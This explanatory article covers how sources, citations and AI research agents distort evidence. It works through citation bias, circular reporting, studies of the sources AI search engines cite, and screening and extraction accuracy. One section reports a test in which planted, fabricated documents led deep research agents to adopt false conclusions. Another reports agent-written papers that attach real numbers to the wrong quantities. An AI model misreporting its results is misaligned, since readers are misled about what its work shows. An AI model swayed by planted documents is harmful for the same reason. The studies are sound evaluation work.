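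Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, instead classified sources in relation to a specific claim. The claim was about the muscles of patients with a particular disease, and he counted a paper as primary data only if it contained experimental data on that claim. Experiments on animals or cell cultures did not qualify, even if they were original research.

A secondary source is often the better one to rely on. In a sound systematic review, the reviewers search by a stated method, apply the same entry rule to every study and judge how well each was designed, so a reader is less likely to be misled by one unusual trial. An independent investigation has a similar advantage over an organisation's report on its own accident, especially if the investigators could inspect the records and question the staff. But for the wording of a law or the date of a decision,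 the original document is better than any summary. Reviews can also contain copying errors and go out of date, so a decisive figure is worth checking against the study it came from, even when the review is good.

### From a paper to an AI summary

The invented case of the hospital manager shows how a finding can change as writers pass it on. All the documents and figures below are invented too.

| Step | What readers learn | What has been lost |
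|---|---|---|
| Hospital's paper, 2024 | Patients missed 130 of 1,000 appointments before text reminders began and 80 of 1,000 afterwards, a relative fall of 38% (95% confidence interval 20% to 53%). The clinics also introduced evening appointments in those months. | Little, although only the hospital holds the records |
| Hospital's press release | Text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%. | The starting rate, the interval and the evening appointments |
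| *Northfield Health Review*, 2025 | A trial found that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%. | The real design, since the study only compared two periods |
| AI summary | Studies show that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%, with links to the release and the *Review*. | The fact that there was only one study |

Nobody in this chain invented a number, but the hospital's press officer shortened the result, the reporter guessed at the design, and the agent mistook two pages for two separate studies. If the manager opens both links, they will find the 38% on both pages, which makes the summary look better supported than it is. Only the paper mentions the evening appointments, which might explain some or all of the fall.

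The reviewer traces a finding back until reaching a document whose authors describe how they made the observation. The trail may end earlier, at a page that gives a figure without its origin. Nobody can then tell how many observations support the claim, and the reviewer should record the origin as unknown.

### How citations built up a claim that the data did not support

Greenberg documented a real case of this in papers written long before AI agents. At least 200 journal articles had stated that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and that it injures the fibres. β amyloid is a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the protein or related molecules in these patients' muscles, and mapped the 675 citations between them.

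Ten of the papers contained original data on whether the molecules were abnormally present. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or refuted the claim. They included work by three independent laboratories on a total of 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data.

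The six papers seem to have been neglected because of their results, not because of who produced them, since two of them came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. One of those two was never cited again by the laboratory's researchers, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

The claim spread mostly through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths (chains of citations from one paper to the next) and found that 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Each new review that cites an older one multiplies the paths, so this growth measures repetition, not new data. By 2007, the critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths.

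Greenberg also gave names to the ways in which authors distorted their sources.

| Distortion | What the citing authors do | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | Six papers with contrary data received 6% of citations to original data |
| Amplification | Support the claim with papers that have no data on it | Reviews cited other reviews |
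| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that had not found the protein in three of its five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that come before other damage |
| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein accumulates early |
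| Back door invention | Present conference abstracts as full papers | 12 abstracts, cited 17 times |

Greenberg tested how much the selective citing mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary data available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same mathematical measure that had identified the four supportive papers as authorities.

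Greenberg studied why people believed the claim but ran no experiment to test whether it was true. His results also depend on how he read the papers, although a second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of them, including all those with original data. He chose one belief in one specialty, so his percentages cannot be assumed to apply to other fields.

Researchers have since found parts of the pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how supporters of an operation to remove cancers that have spread to the lung heavily cited one another, while an article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* reports that five of the six most-cited researchers on chlorinated pools and childhood asthma worked in one group. One study in that literature appeared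 in two publications, a year apart. The bias can also be much milder than in Greenberg's case. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that papers finding harm from the chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers with negative results.

This makes following references a poor way for a research agent to look for disagreement. An agent that started from the myositis reviews would almost certainly have found the four supportive papers and could easily have missed the other six. It would have had a much better chance of finding all ten by searching for original data on the claim itself, as a systematic reviewer would.

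### Circular reporting and the arithmetic of copies

Circular reporting happens when several reports seem to confirm one another but trace back to one origin. Sometimes a copy is cited as the source for the original, as when a volunteer adds an unsourced statement to an online encyclopaedia, a journalist copies it into a newspaper, and another volunteer cites the newspaper as the source for the encyclopaedia article.

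A short calculation shows how much the mistake can matter. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is true, a probability of 20%, and that each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. These numbers are invented. For independent reports, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

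odds after three reports = 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If the second and third reports copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

In many real cases, a reviewer suspects that one source copied another but can't prove it. Suppose a writer working alone would report the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If a later writer had an even chance of copying the first report, the chance of seeing the later report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The later report's ratio falls from 4 to 1.5.

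| Evidence found | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three copies of one report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report and two more, each with an even chance of being a copy | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Three independent reports in favour and two against | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The last row assumes that each contrary report has a ratio of 1/4. An agent that finds the three favourable reports but misses the two contrary ones arrives at 94%, although the full evidence gives 50%. Selective citation can therefore distort the result as much as copying, even when every favourable report is independent.

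Authors can also repeat an error without copying anyone. Greenberg criticised the four supportive myositis papers for relying on reagents that did not clearly distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Another laboratory using the same reagents could have made the same mistake without reading those papers. Before treating two reports as independent, a reviewer should check whether they share data, methods, staff or funding, as well as text.

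### What AI search systems cite

The content farms that Anthropic's early agents preferred are full of copied material, so an agent that favours them is likely to count copies as independent confirmation. Anthropic published no figure for how common the problem was, although it used an LLM judge to score its agents' reports on source quality, including whether they used primary sources over "lower-quality secondary sources". Later studies measured citations on a much larger scale, but they mostly tested assistants and search engines that give short answers, so they are only a rough guide to deep research agents.

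In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the types of source that AI models cite suit the subject of the question. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, and obtained 761,495 citations that they could check against the text of the cited page. For each citation, GPT-4o-mini classified the subject of the question and the type of source, and a table drawn up in advance and rated by experts gave the combination a score from 1 to 5. For example, a personal blog might be an acceptable source on cooking but not on medicine.

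Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of the citations, company pages for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5%, and research papers for 8.8%. By the table's standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. For most models, that rate nearly doubled on subjects such as health and money, where bad advice can do serious harm. These rates may be too low, because forums often blocked the program that collected the pages and so were left out of the sample.

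Models that chose suitable sources more often did not report them more accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the cited page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Across all ten models, 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source. Few citations had both faults, and the published shares imply that about half of all citations had at least one. Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off between source suitability and accurate reporting, but they tested models from only five providers, so the pattern could depend heavily on which providers were included.

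Readers can tell little about the quality of the sources from the answer alone. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the page they pointed to.

Reviewers who use a suitability table rate sources by category, so they will reject a specialist's careful blog and accept a poor paper. Anthropic, however, listed personal blogs among the good sources its agents had overlooked. Source type can help reviewers decide where to look first, but they still have to read the page.

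Jin and colleagues instead scored individual pages, and in February 2026 they published results for 3,996 pages that 12 systems had cited or returned for 100 questions. The eight measures were relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clear layout, the site's reputation, and how openly the page identifies its owner and its author. GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems, including Google's ordinary search, scored between 78.3 and 81.8.

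The order of those ten means little. An LLM judge assigned the scores, and the researchers calibrated it on only 45 pages marked by two graduate students. On a five-point scale, the judge's average error was 0.2 for a page's overall mark and 0.9 for freshness. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. The ranking may still be right, but this affiliation is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the evaluation.

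It is also unclear how far a better model can make up for a poor search tool. Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers explained 96% of the variation in source suitability. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, cited its sources much more accurately than the company's standard model, but the sources it chose were hardly better. Jin and colleagues, however, found that with Tavily, the lowest-ranked tool, DeepSeek's source score was 70.1 without reasoning and 75.8 with it. The version without reasoning scored 76.0 with GenseeAI's tool. In one case they examined, the reasoning model detected that Tavily's results did not address some of the user's requirements and searched again. Deep research agents also search repeatedly, so their models may influence the choice of sources more than the models Seo and colleagues tested did.

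AI search finds some websites that traditional search does not. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. They based most of the queries on topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, many about entertainment and sport. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI search and 38% came up in both AI and traditional search. The AI engines gave fewer links per answer, averaging 4.3 against 10.3 for the traditional engines.

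The extra variety did not make the sources more credible. Zhang and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news and media outlets, and none of the AI engines outscored Bing. Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the citations to rated sites across all the engines, and 41% of Gemini's. Even when accurate, Wikipedia articles are secondary by design, so an agent that cites one still has to find the source behind it. The ratings are also a crude measure, since much of Bing's lead came from links to its own website, bing.com.

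None of these three studies measured whether the cited pages shared an origin. Five websites may carry five separate investigations or the same news agency story, and counting domains can't distinguish the two cases. In Zhang and colleagues' data, ChatGPT linked to the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than Google or Bing did, which makes it easier to see when several outlets are using the same report. Nobody has counted how many independent observations support the claims in a typical AI-written report, so the extent of circular reporting, a known risk in these systems, is still unknown.

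### How much one misleading document can do

A single bad source can decide a report's conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 research tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*. For each task, a language model wrote a false conclusion and documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and were attributed to institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers checked by hand that every conclusion was false. They kept 5,933 documents that five models with web access had all judged misleading, and placed them only in the material available to the test agents, not on the public web.

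Two open-source agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each did the tasks with three different models. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. None of the reports were misled when there was no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% were when there was one.

Adding more documents changed little. The average rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. One document had already persuaded the agents in more than half the cases, so the small change is weak evidence that they recognised the extra documents as repetitions. The rate for Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The agent may have treated the extra documents as confirmation, or it may have been more likely to read at least one of them.

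Appearance and timing had more effect. In the open-source systems, documents that looked like research papers misled the agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the document to a less prestigious institution reduced the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. A document's position in the search results made almost no difference. The rate was 40.5% when the document was present at the start, but 85.5% when the researchers introduced it just before the agent wrote its report. When an agent sees a false claim early, other evidence has time to displace it, so a reviewer with little time has good reason to check late additions first.

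Zhu and colleagues then tried two defences on DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model.

| Defence | Reports that still adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Instructions to verify evidence before relying on it | 37% to 57% |
| A second agent that checked and revised the finished report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The instructions told the agent to back any claim critical to its conclusion with primary sources or independent reliable evidence. The advice is sound, but at least a third of reports still went wrong. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the misleading document again. This may be why using both defences with the weakest model gave a worse result than using either alone. A proper check needs some evidence that the first agent did not supply.

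These rates do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The documents were written to fit each question, and pages on the open web will rarely match a question so closely. Gemini received the documents as local files, which a system might reasonably trust more than an unfamiliar website. The researchers had also revised or discarded any document that a model accepted when asked to judge it. The fact that all five models rejected every document in that test therefore does not show that agents can generally spot misleading documents when asked and simply fail to check.

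### A labelling scheme with four fields

Describing each source in four separate fields is more useful than giving it a single quality score. A single score cannot distinguish a company's careful report on its own product from a careless news story, even though the two need different checks.

| Field | Question to answer | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | Did this document first record what the claim states? | Primary, secondary, unknown |
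| Independence | Which original observation does it rest on? | A code for each origin, or unknown |
| Interest | Who gains if readers believe the claim? | A named interest, none found, unknown |
| Reliability | How well can the method behind it establish the claim? | High, moderate or low, with the reason |

Each set of labels applies to one source and one claim. An agent can fill in the labels, but it can get them wrong, so a person should check the labels for any decisive claim.

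The independence field takes the most work. Documents that rest on the same data share a code, even if their publishers are unrelated. *Micropublications*, a data model for biomedical literature, similarly lets readers trace a claim through its citations to the underlying data and methods. An agent's report needs a much simpler version, with one code for each study, investigation or witness.

Here is how the manager might label the evidence for the claim that text reminders reduce missed appointments. The sources are again invented.

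| Source | Type | Origin | Interest | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's paper | Primary | A | Evaluates its own scheme | Low: the clinics also added evening appointments |
| Hospital's press release | Secondary | A | Promotes the hospital | Low: omits the design |
| *Northfield Health Review* | Secondary | A | None found | Low: calls the study a trial |
| Report by a reminder company | Primary | B | Sells reminders | Low: describes no method |
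| University's systematic review | Secondary | C to H | None found | High: six randomised trials and a stated search |

The manager's five documents trace back to eight origins. Three of the documents together provide one weak observation, while the systematic review alone contributes six origins. If the review had included the hospital's paper, that paper's origin would still count only once.

Keeping the fields separate also prevents some common shortcuts. A rule that favoured primary sources would choose the hospital and the company over the review, and one that excluded every interested party would discard the only paper that mentions the evening appointments. When a source's origin is unknown, it is safest not to count it until somebody has traced the origin.

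The primary and secondary labels need rechecking whenever the claim changes. If the report said only that the hospital had announced a 38% fall, the press release would be the primary source and highly reliable evidence of the announcement.

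## How reliable are the labels and figures that agents extract?

An agent that fills in a table of evidence screens records for relevance, assigns categories such as "randomised trial", and extracts values such as the number of appointments patients missed. It can do one of these tasks well and another badly, so readers learn very little from a single accuracy figure for "AI extraction".

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested how well 22 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) extracted information from the papers in one real review. The best models gave the right publication year for 97% of papers. Their labels for each paper's computational approach overlapped with the researchers' labels by only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model found a quarter of the limitations that the researchers had recorded from the papers.

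### Screening records

Suppose a search on appointment reminders returns 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. If the screening tool has a sensitivity of 95%, it keeps 95 of the 100. If its specificity, the share of irrelevant records that it rejects, is 90%, it also keeps 490 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95 | 490 | 585 |
| Rejected | 5 | 4,410 | 4,415 |
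| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The manager now has 585 records to read instead of 5,000, but the tool missed five relevant studies. Of the 585 records, 95 are relevant, a precision of 16%. The tool classified 4,505 records correctly, an accuracy of 90.1%. Accuracy is misleading when relevant records are rare, because a tool that rejected everything would be right about 4,900 records and score 98% without finding a single relevant study.

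In *APOE genotype and the effect of statins on lipid outcomes*, a medical meta-analysis, human reviewers selected 242 of 4,352 records. ASReview, a machine-learning tool that ranks records by likely relevance, placed only 71 of those 242 in its own top 242, a sensitivity of 29%. Its specificity was 96% and its accuracy works out at 92%, although rejecting every record would have been 94% accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ASReview, because people normally read down its ranking until relevant records stop appearing, rather than stopping at a fixed point.

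The largest recent test suggests that newer models are hardly better at screening than older ones. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (October 2026), Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven older ones such as GPT-4o. They used 34,528 records from 24 published reviews and took the original reviewers' decisions as the reference. To limit costs, they ran six of the newer models only on a sample of 1,726 records. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the reference. The average was 0.347 for the older models and 0.365 for the newer ones.

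An MCC is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the share of records that are relevant. The invented tool above scores 0.37 when 2% of records are relevant, but would score 0.77 at 21%, the share in the sample. By that comparison, the models screened much worse than the invented tool. Their average may be slightly too low, because two of the 24 reviews contain no excluded records, which leaves the MCC undefined, and common software returns 0 in such cases. Some other reviews have only one or two relevant records in the sample, so a gain of 0.018 could easily be noise.

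The choice of review mattered more than the choice of model, so a manager can't assume that a tool's published sensitivity will hold for a new question. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 LLM-based screening models with a pooled sensitivity of 81% (95% confidence interval 62% to 92%). Individual studies have reported sensitivities of 96% to 100%.

Reviewers can usually raise sensitivity by accepting more irrelevant records. Zabaleta and Lin did this by having several models vote on each record and including it if enough of them voted for it. One voting rule found every relevant record in the test set, with a precision of 27.5%, and left people only about a tenth of the records to read. Accepting a sensitivity of 98% in the test set raised precision to 41%.

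Perfect recall in a test set doesn't guarantee perfect recall afterward. The test set held at most 52 relevant records, and Zabaleta and Lin had chosen the voting rule because it did well on them. They then applied the rule to 40,981 other records and had people check every record it kept, and they found 1,767 relevant ones. They also read 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two that the rule should have kept. That 0.4% error rate implies about 147 missed studies among all the rejected records and a recall of roughly 92%. With only two errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%. The check doesn't cover records that the search never returned.

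#### When two models agree

Some review teams use a second model as a second reviewer. Huotala and colleagues found that models usually agreed with each other (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they call this ambiguous. The models share much of their training data, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review that used DeepSeek and Mistral models to screen separately, likewise treats their agreement as a sign of consistency, not accuracy. A second model is still useful if the team sends disagreements to a person or keeps every record that either model selects, which raises recall but lowers precision.

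Human reviewers also disagree with each other. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested ISLaR, a commercial-style review platform, on 160 abstracts. The two human decisions conflicted on 22 of them, and a third person resolved these conflicts. ISLaR found 107 of the 119 abstracts that people included. Six of its 29 errors were on abstracts that had also divided the human reviewers. A decision counted as a model error may therefore sometimes be defensible, or even correct if the reference label is wrong.

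### Assigning categories

Zabaleta and Lin scored three sets of categories with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of different labels across both lists. If a person labels a study "text message" and "outpatient" and the agent labels it "text message" and "inpatient", they share one label out of three and the score is 0.33. The best open-weight models scored 0.70 for a paper's subject area, 0.61 for the stage of a review that it studied and 0.37 for its computational approach. The last two use categories the researchers devised for their review, whose boundaries are harder to learn from a short definition. One person's reading may also have shaped the reference labels, because the published audit checked an annotator's agreement with earlier decisions and did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

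Reviewers have tested models most often on risk of bias, a judgment about whether how a study was run could have distorted its result. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3 with human reviewers using RoB 2, a detailed tool for judging randomised trials. ChatGPT-o3's balanced accuracy was 0.57. This measure averages the accuracy for each category so that common categories don't dominate. In *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, ChatGPT gave the same overall judgment as the research team for 17 of 36 studies.

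Models do much better on some parts of the judgment than on others. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) describes a test by Lai and colleagues in which ChatGPT was right about whether clinicians knew their patients' treatment in 96.7% of trials, but right about how researchers had generated the random sequence in only 56.7%. In 57% of their errors, the models had found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In the other 43%, they had misidentified or missed the evidence. A quotation beside the label would help a reviewer see the first kind of error at once, but the reviewer would have to go back to the paper to find the second kind.

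### Extracting values

When models extract values, omission is a bigger problem than invention. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini extracted statistical results, study details and judgments about bias from randomised trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. What they extracted was mostly right, but all three left out key information.

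*SciLitBench* shows the same pattern for longer answers. Some models reached 92% precision when extracting papers' results and 82% when extracting their limitations, but these models extracted little. No model recovered more than 30% of the results or 25% of the limitations. These scores are less certain than the score for publication years because they came from an LLM judge, which Zabaleta and Lin calibrated against human assessments. Still, a reader who checked only the entries in such a table would find few errors and have no reason to suspect that so much was missing.

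Small error rates also add up across a row. If an agent fills in six fields and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, only 53% of rows will be entirely correct. Zabaleta and Lin ran 1,000 papers through the whole process using Llama 3.3-70B. Of the 33 that reached the extraction stage, only four had every evaluated field right. The sample is small, but it shows why per-field averages can hide how few whole records are usable without correction.

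People still use models for this work because models are fast. Macnamara's article comments on a 2025 study by Jansen and colleagues, in which eight models together took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from psychology studies. The researchers estimated that a person would have needed more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, and was consistently below that of human coders. However, this comparison assumes the human coders were right, because their data served as the reference, so no model could have scored higher than they did.

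### otto-SR and the doubts about it

The strongest claim that AI does better than people comes from otto-SR, a workflow for automating systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto, first appeared in June 2025. It describes tests of the workflow on all three tasks and compares it with graduate-level researchers on screening and extraction. The workflow used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians.

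| Task | Sample | Reference standard | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Original reviewers' decisions after reading full texts | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Extracting values | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | Original data after blinded adjudication | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |
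| Judging risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Original judgments after blinded adjudication | Agreement 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the tool | Not compared |

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

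There seems to be no formal published critique of this work. The librarian writing on UBC Wiki says there was no way to assess otto-SR, even after conversations with the developers, because it was not publicly available. The page still listed it as unreleased in 2026. The objection is serious because the developers have an interest in the result and outsiders cannot repeat the test on reviews they choose themselves.

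The human comparison shows only how well those particular researchers did, and their sensitivity of 81.7% would be poor for a careful review team. In the Cochrane exercise, two people checked every discrepancy, so the changed conclusions came from otto-SR and human reviewers together. Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original Cochrane searches.

For the extraction result, adjudicators corrected the original data before scoring, so a human error could count against the humans. The same error would have counted against the model in the study by Jansen and colleagues. This difference could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, though the models, fields and instructions also differed.

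otto-SR's figures for risk of bias are also less impressive than they look beside ChatGPT-o3's 0.57. Its agreement of 0.98 with RoB 2 was measured with Gwet's AC2, which can give partial credit for near misses and can be very high when most studies deserve the same label. Balanced accuracy, by contrast, gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Without a table of every judgment, a reader can't tell how otto-SR did on the few studies that deserved a different label.

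### How label errors distort totals

Reports often turn labels into totals, such as "12% of studies measured patient satisfaction". Errors in opposite directions do not simply cancel out. Suppose the true share is 10%, and an agent labels studies with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These numbers are invented. The share that appears in the report is:

apparent share = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%

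The agent misses a fifth of the studies that should have the label, but it still labels too many studies overall. There are nine times as many studies that should not have the label, so wrongly labelling 5% of them adds more to the total than the misses subtract.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

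Here that gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The correction is very sensitive to its inputs. If the specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the same apparent share of 12.5% would mean a true share of only 7.5%.

People have to estimate the error rates by hand-labelling a random sample of studies from the same collection. In a sample of 620, the label would be correct for about 62, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. The other 558 would be enough to estimate specificity to within about two points. Error rates from another collection may not apply, since performance varies so much between reviews.

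A hand-labelled sample of that size is also enough to estimate the share without the agent, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. Adding the agent's automatic labels for thousands of documents can narrow that margin modestly. If the hand labels show that 64% of the agent's "yes" answers are right and 2.3% of its "no" answers are wrong, the estimated share is 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, which is again 10%. The margin is then about 1.7 points, provided the full collection is much larger than the sample.

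#### Comparisons between groups

Label errors also make real differences look smaller. If 20% of hospital studies and 10% of clinic studies measured satisfaction, the agent above would report 20% and 12.5%. The reported gap would be 7.5 points instead of 10, and a statistical test would be more likely to miss it. Error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose the true share is 10% in both old and new papers, but specificity is 90% for the old ones because they describe their methods less clearly. The agent would report a fall from 17% to 12.5%, even though the true share did not change.

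*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. It uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong statistical result because of labels produced by the researcher's choice of model or prompt, whether or not the researcher intends it. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of a text with some set-ups. Models led to missed effects more often than to false ones, as the shrinking gap above would suggest. When the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, the conclusion was wrong almost 70% of the time.

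Neither high labelling accuracy nor careful prompting removed the risk. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed with each other, so a task that people find easy to label is not necessarily safe to give to a model. The study also tested 21 ways of combining human labels with statistical corrections. Using 100 human labels alone was better for avoiding false effects than using 100,000 labels from a model. But 100 labels can reveal only large differences.

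### A real number attached to the wrong quantity

Agents that run their own experiments make a related mistake with numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the unsupported numbers in agent-written papers were invented. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, had written the papers for *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open scientific problems. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity, and commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication.

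Two annotators from the research team used the agents' files to label 256 numbers from 18 papers. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source there. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the study estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. The six with no source were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

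| What went wrong | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but this was the standard deviation from another run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the new method belonged to the method it was meant to improve on |
| Wrong aggregation | An "average over three runs" came from a single run |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timing of 1.57 seconds |

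Searching the files for each number missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because nearly all of them appeared somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks what each number describes.

1. It takes each number from the paper with the text around it, or with the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It skips whole numbers and values with only one significant digit.
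2. It looks for the value in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding. It ignores the agent's own prose, code and notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. It compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. If C is the set of words in the paper and E is the set in the file entry, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), so sharing more words raises it.
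4. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. In one paper, the sentence containing 0.8749 described a "half-chain entropy", and a file contained 0.87487 under almost the same name, so the program certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as a method's result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

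The annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. They also found support for 80 of the 126 results it did not certify, which it had often missed because a sentence held several numbers or the files used vague labels. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a number, not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among the claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were sound.

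The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. These are minimum figures, and the one for GPT-6 Astra is based on only four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the LLM judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge checked only a few headline numbers in each paper, and those may have been more reliable than the rest.

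All of this evidence comes from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and the annotators belonged to the team that built the program. Nobody has run the same test on reports that agents compile from other people's publications, but the same mistake is easy to make in them. In the invented hospital paper, missed appointments fell from 13% to 8%. A claim that reminders "cut missed appointments by 8%" would pass a check that searches the paper for the number, even though 8% is the rate that remained.

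### Writing the codebook before the agent starts

A codebook defines each field, its permitted answers and the rule for hard cases. Researchers write one so that two people reading the same paper will give the same answer, and an agent needs one for the same reason. When Zabaleta and Lin told models to apply explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria, the average screening score was 28.8% higher than with a general request to classify. The score combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

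In the manager's case, an entry for study design could have prevented the *Northfield Health Review*'s mistake from entering the table.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How did the researchers decide who received reminders? |
| "Randomised trial" | The paper says that chance decided |
| "Before-and-after comparison" | The paper compares a period without reminders to a later one with them |
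| "Other" | Any other method, with a short description |
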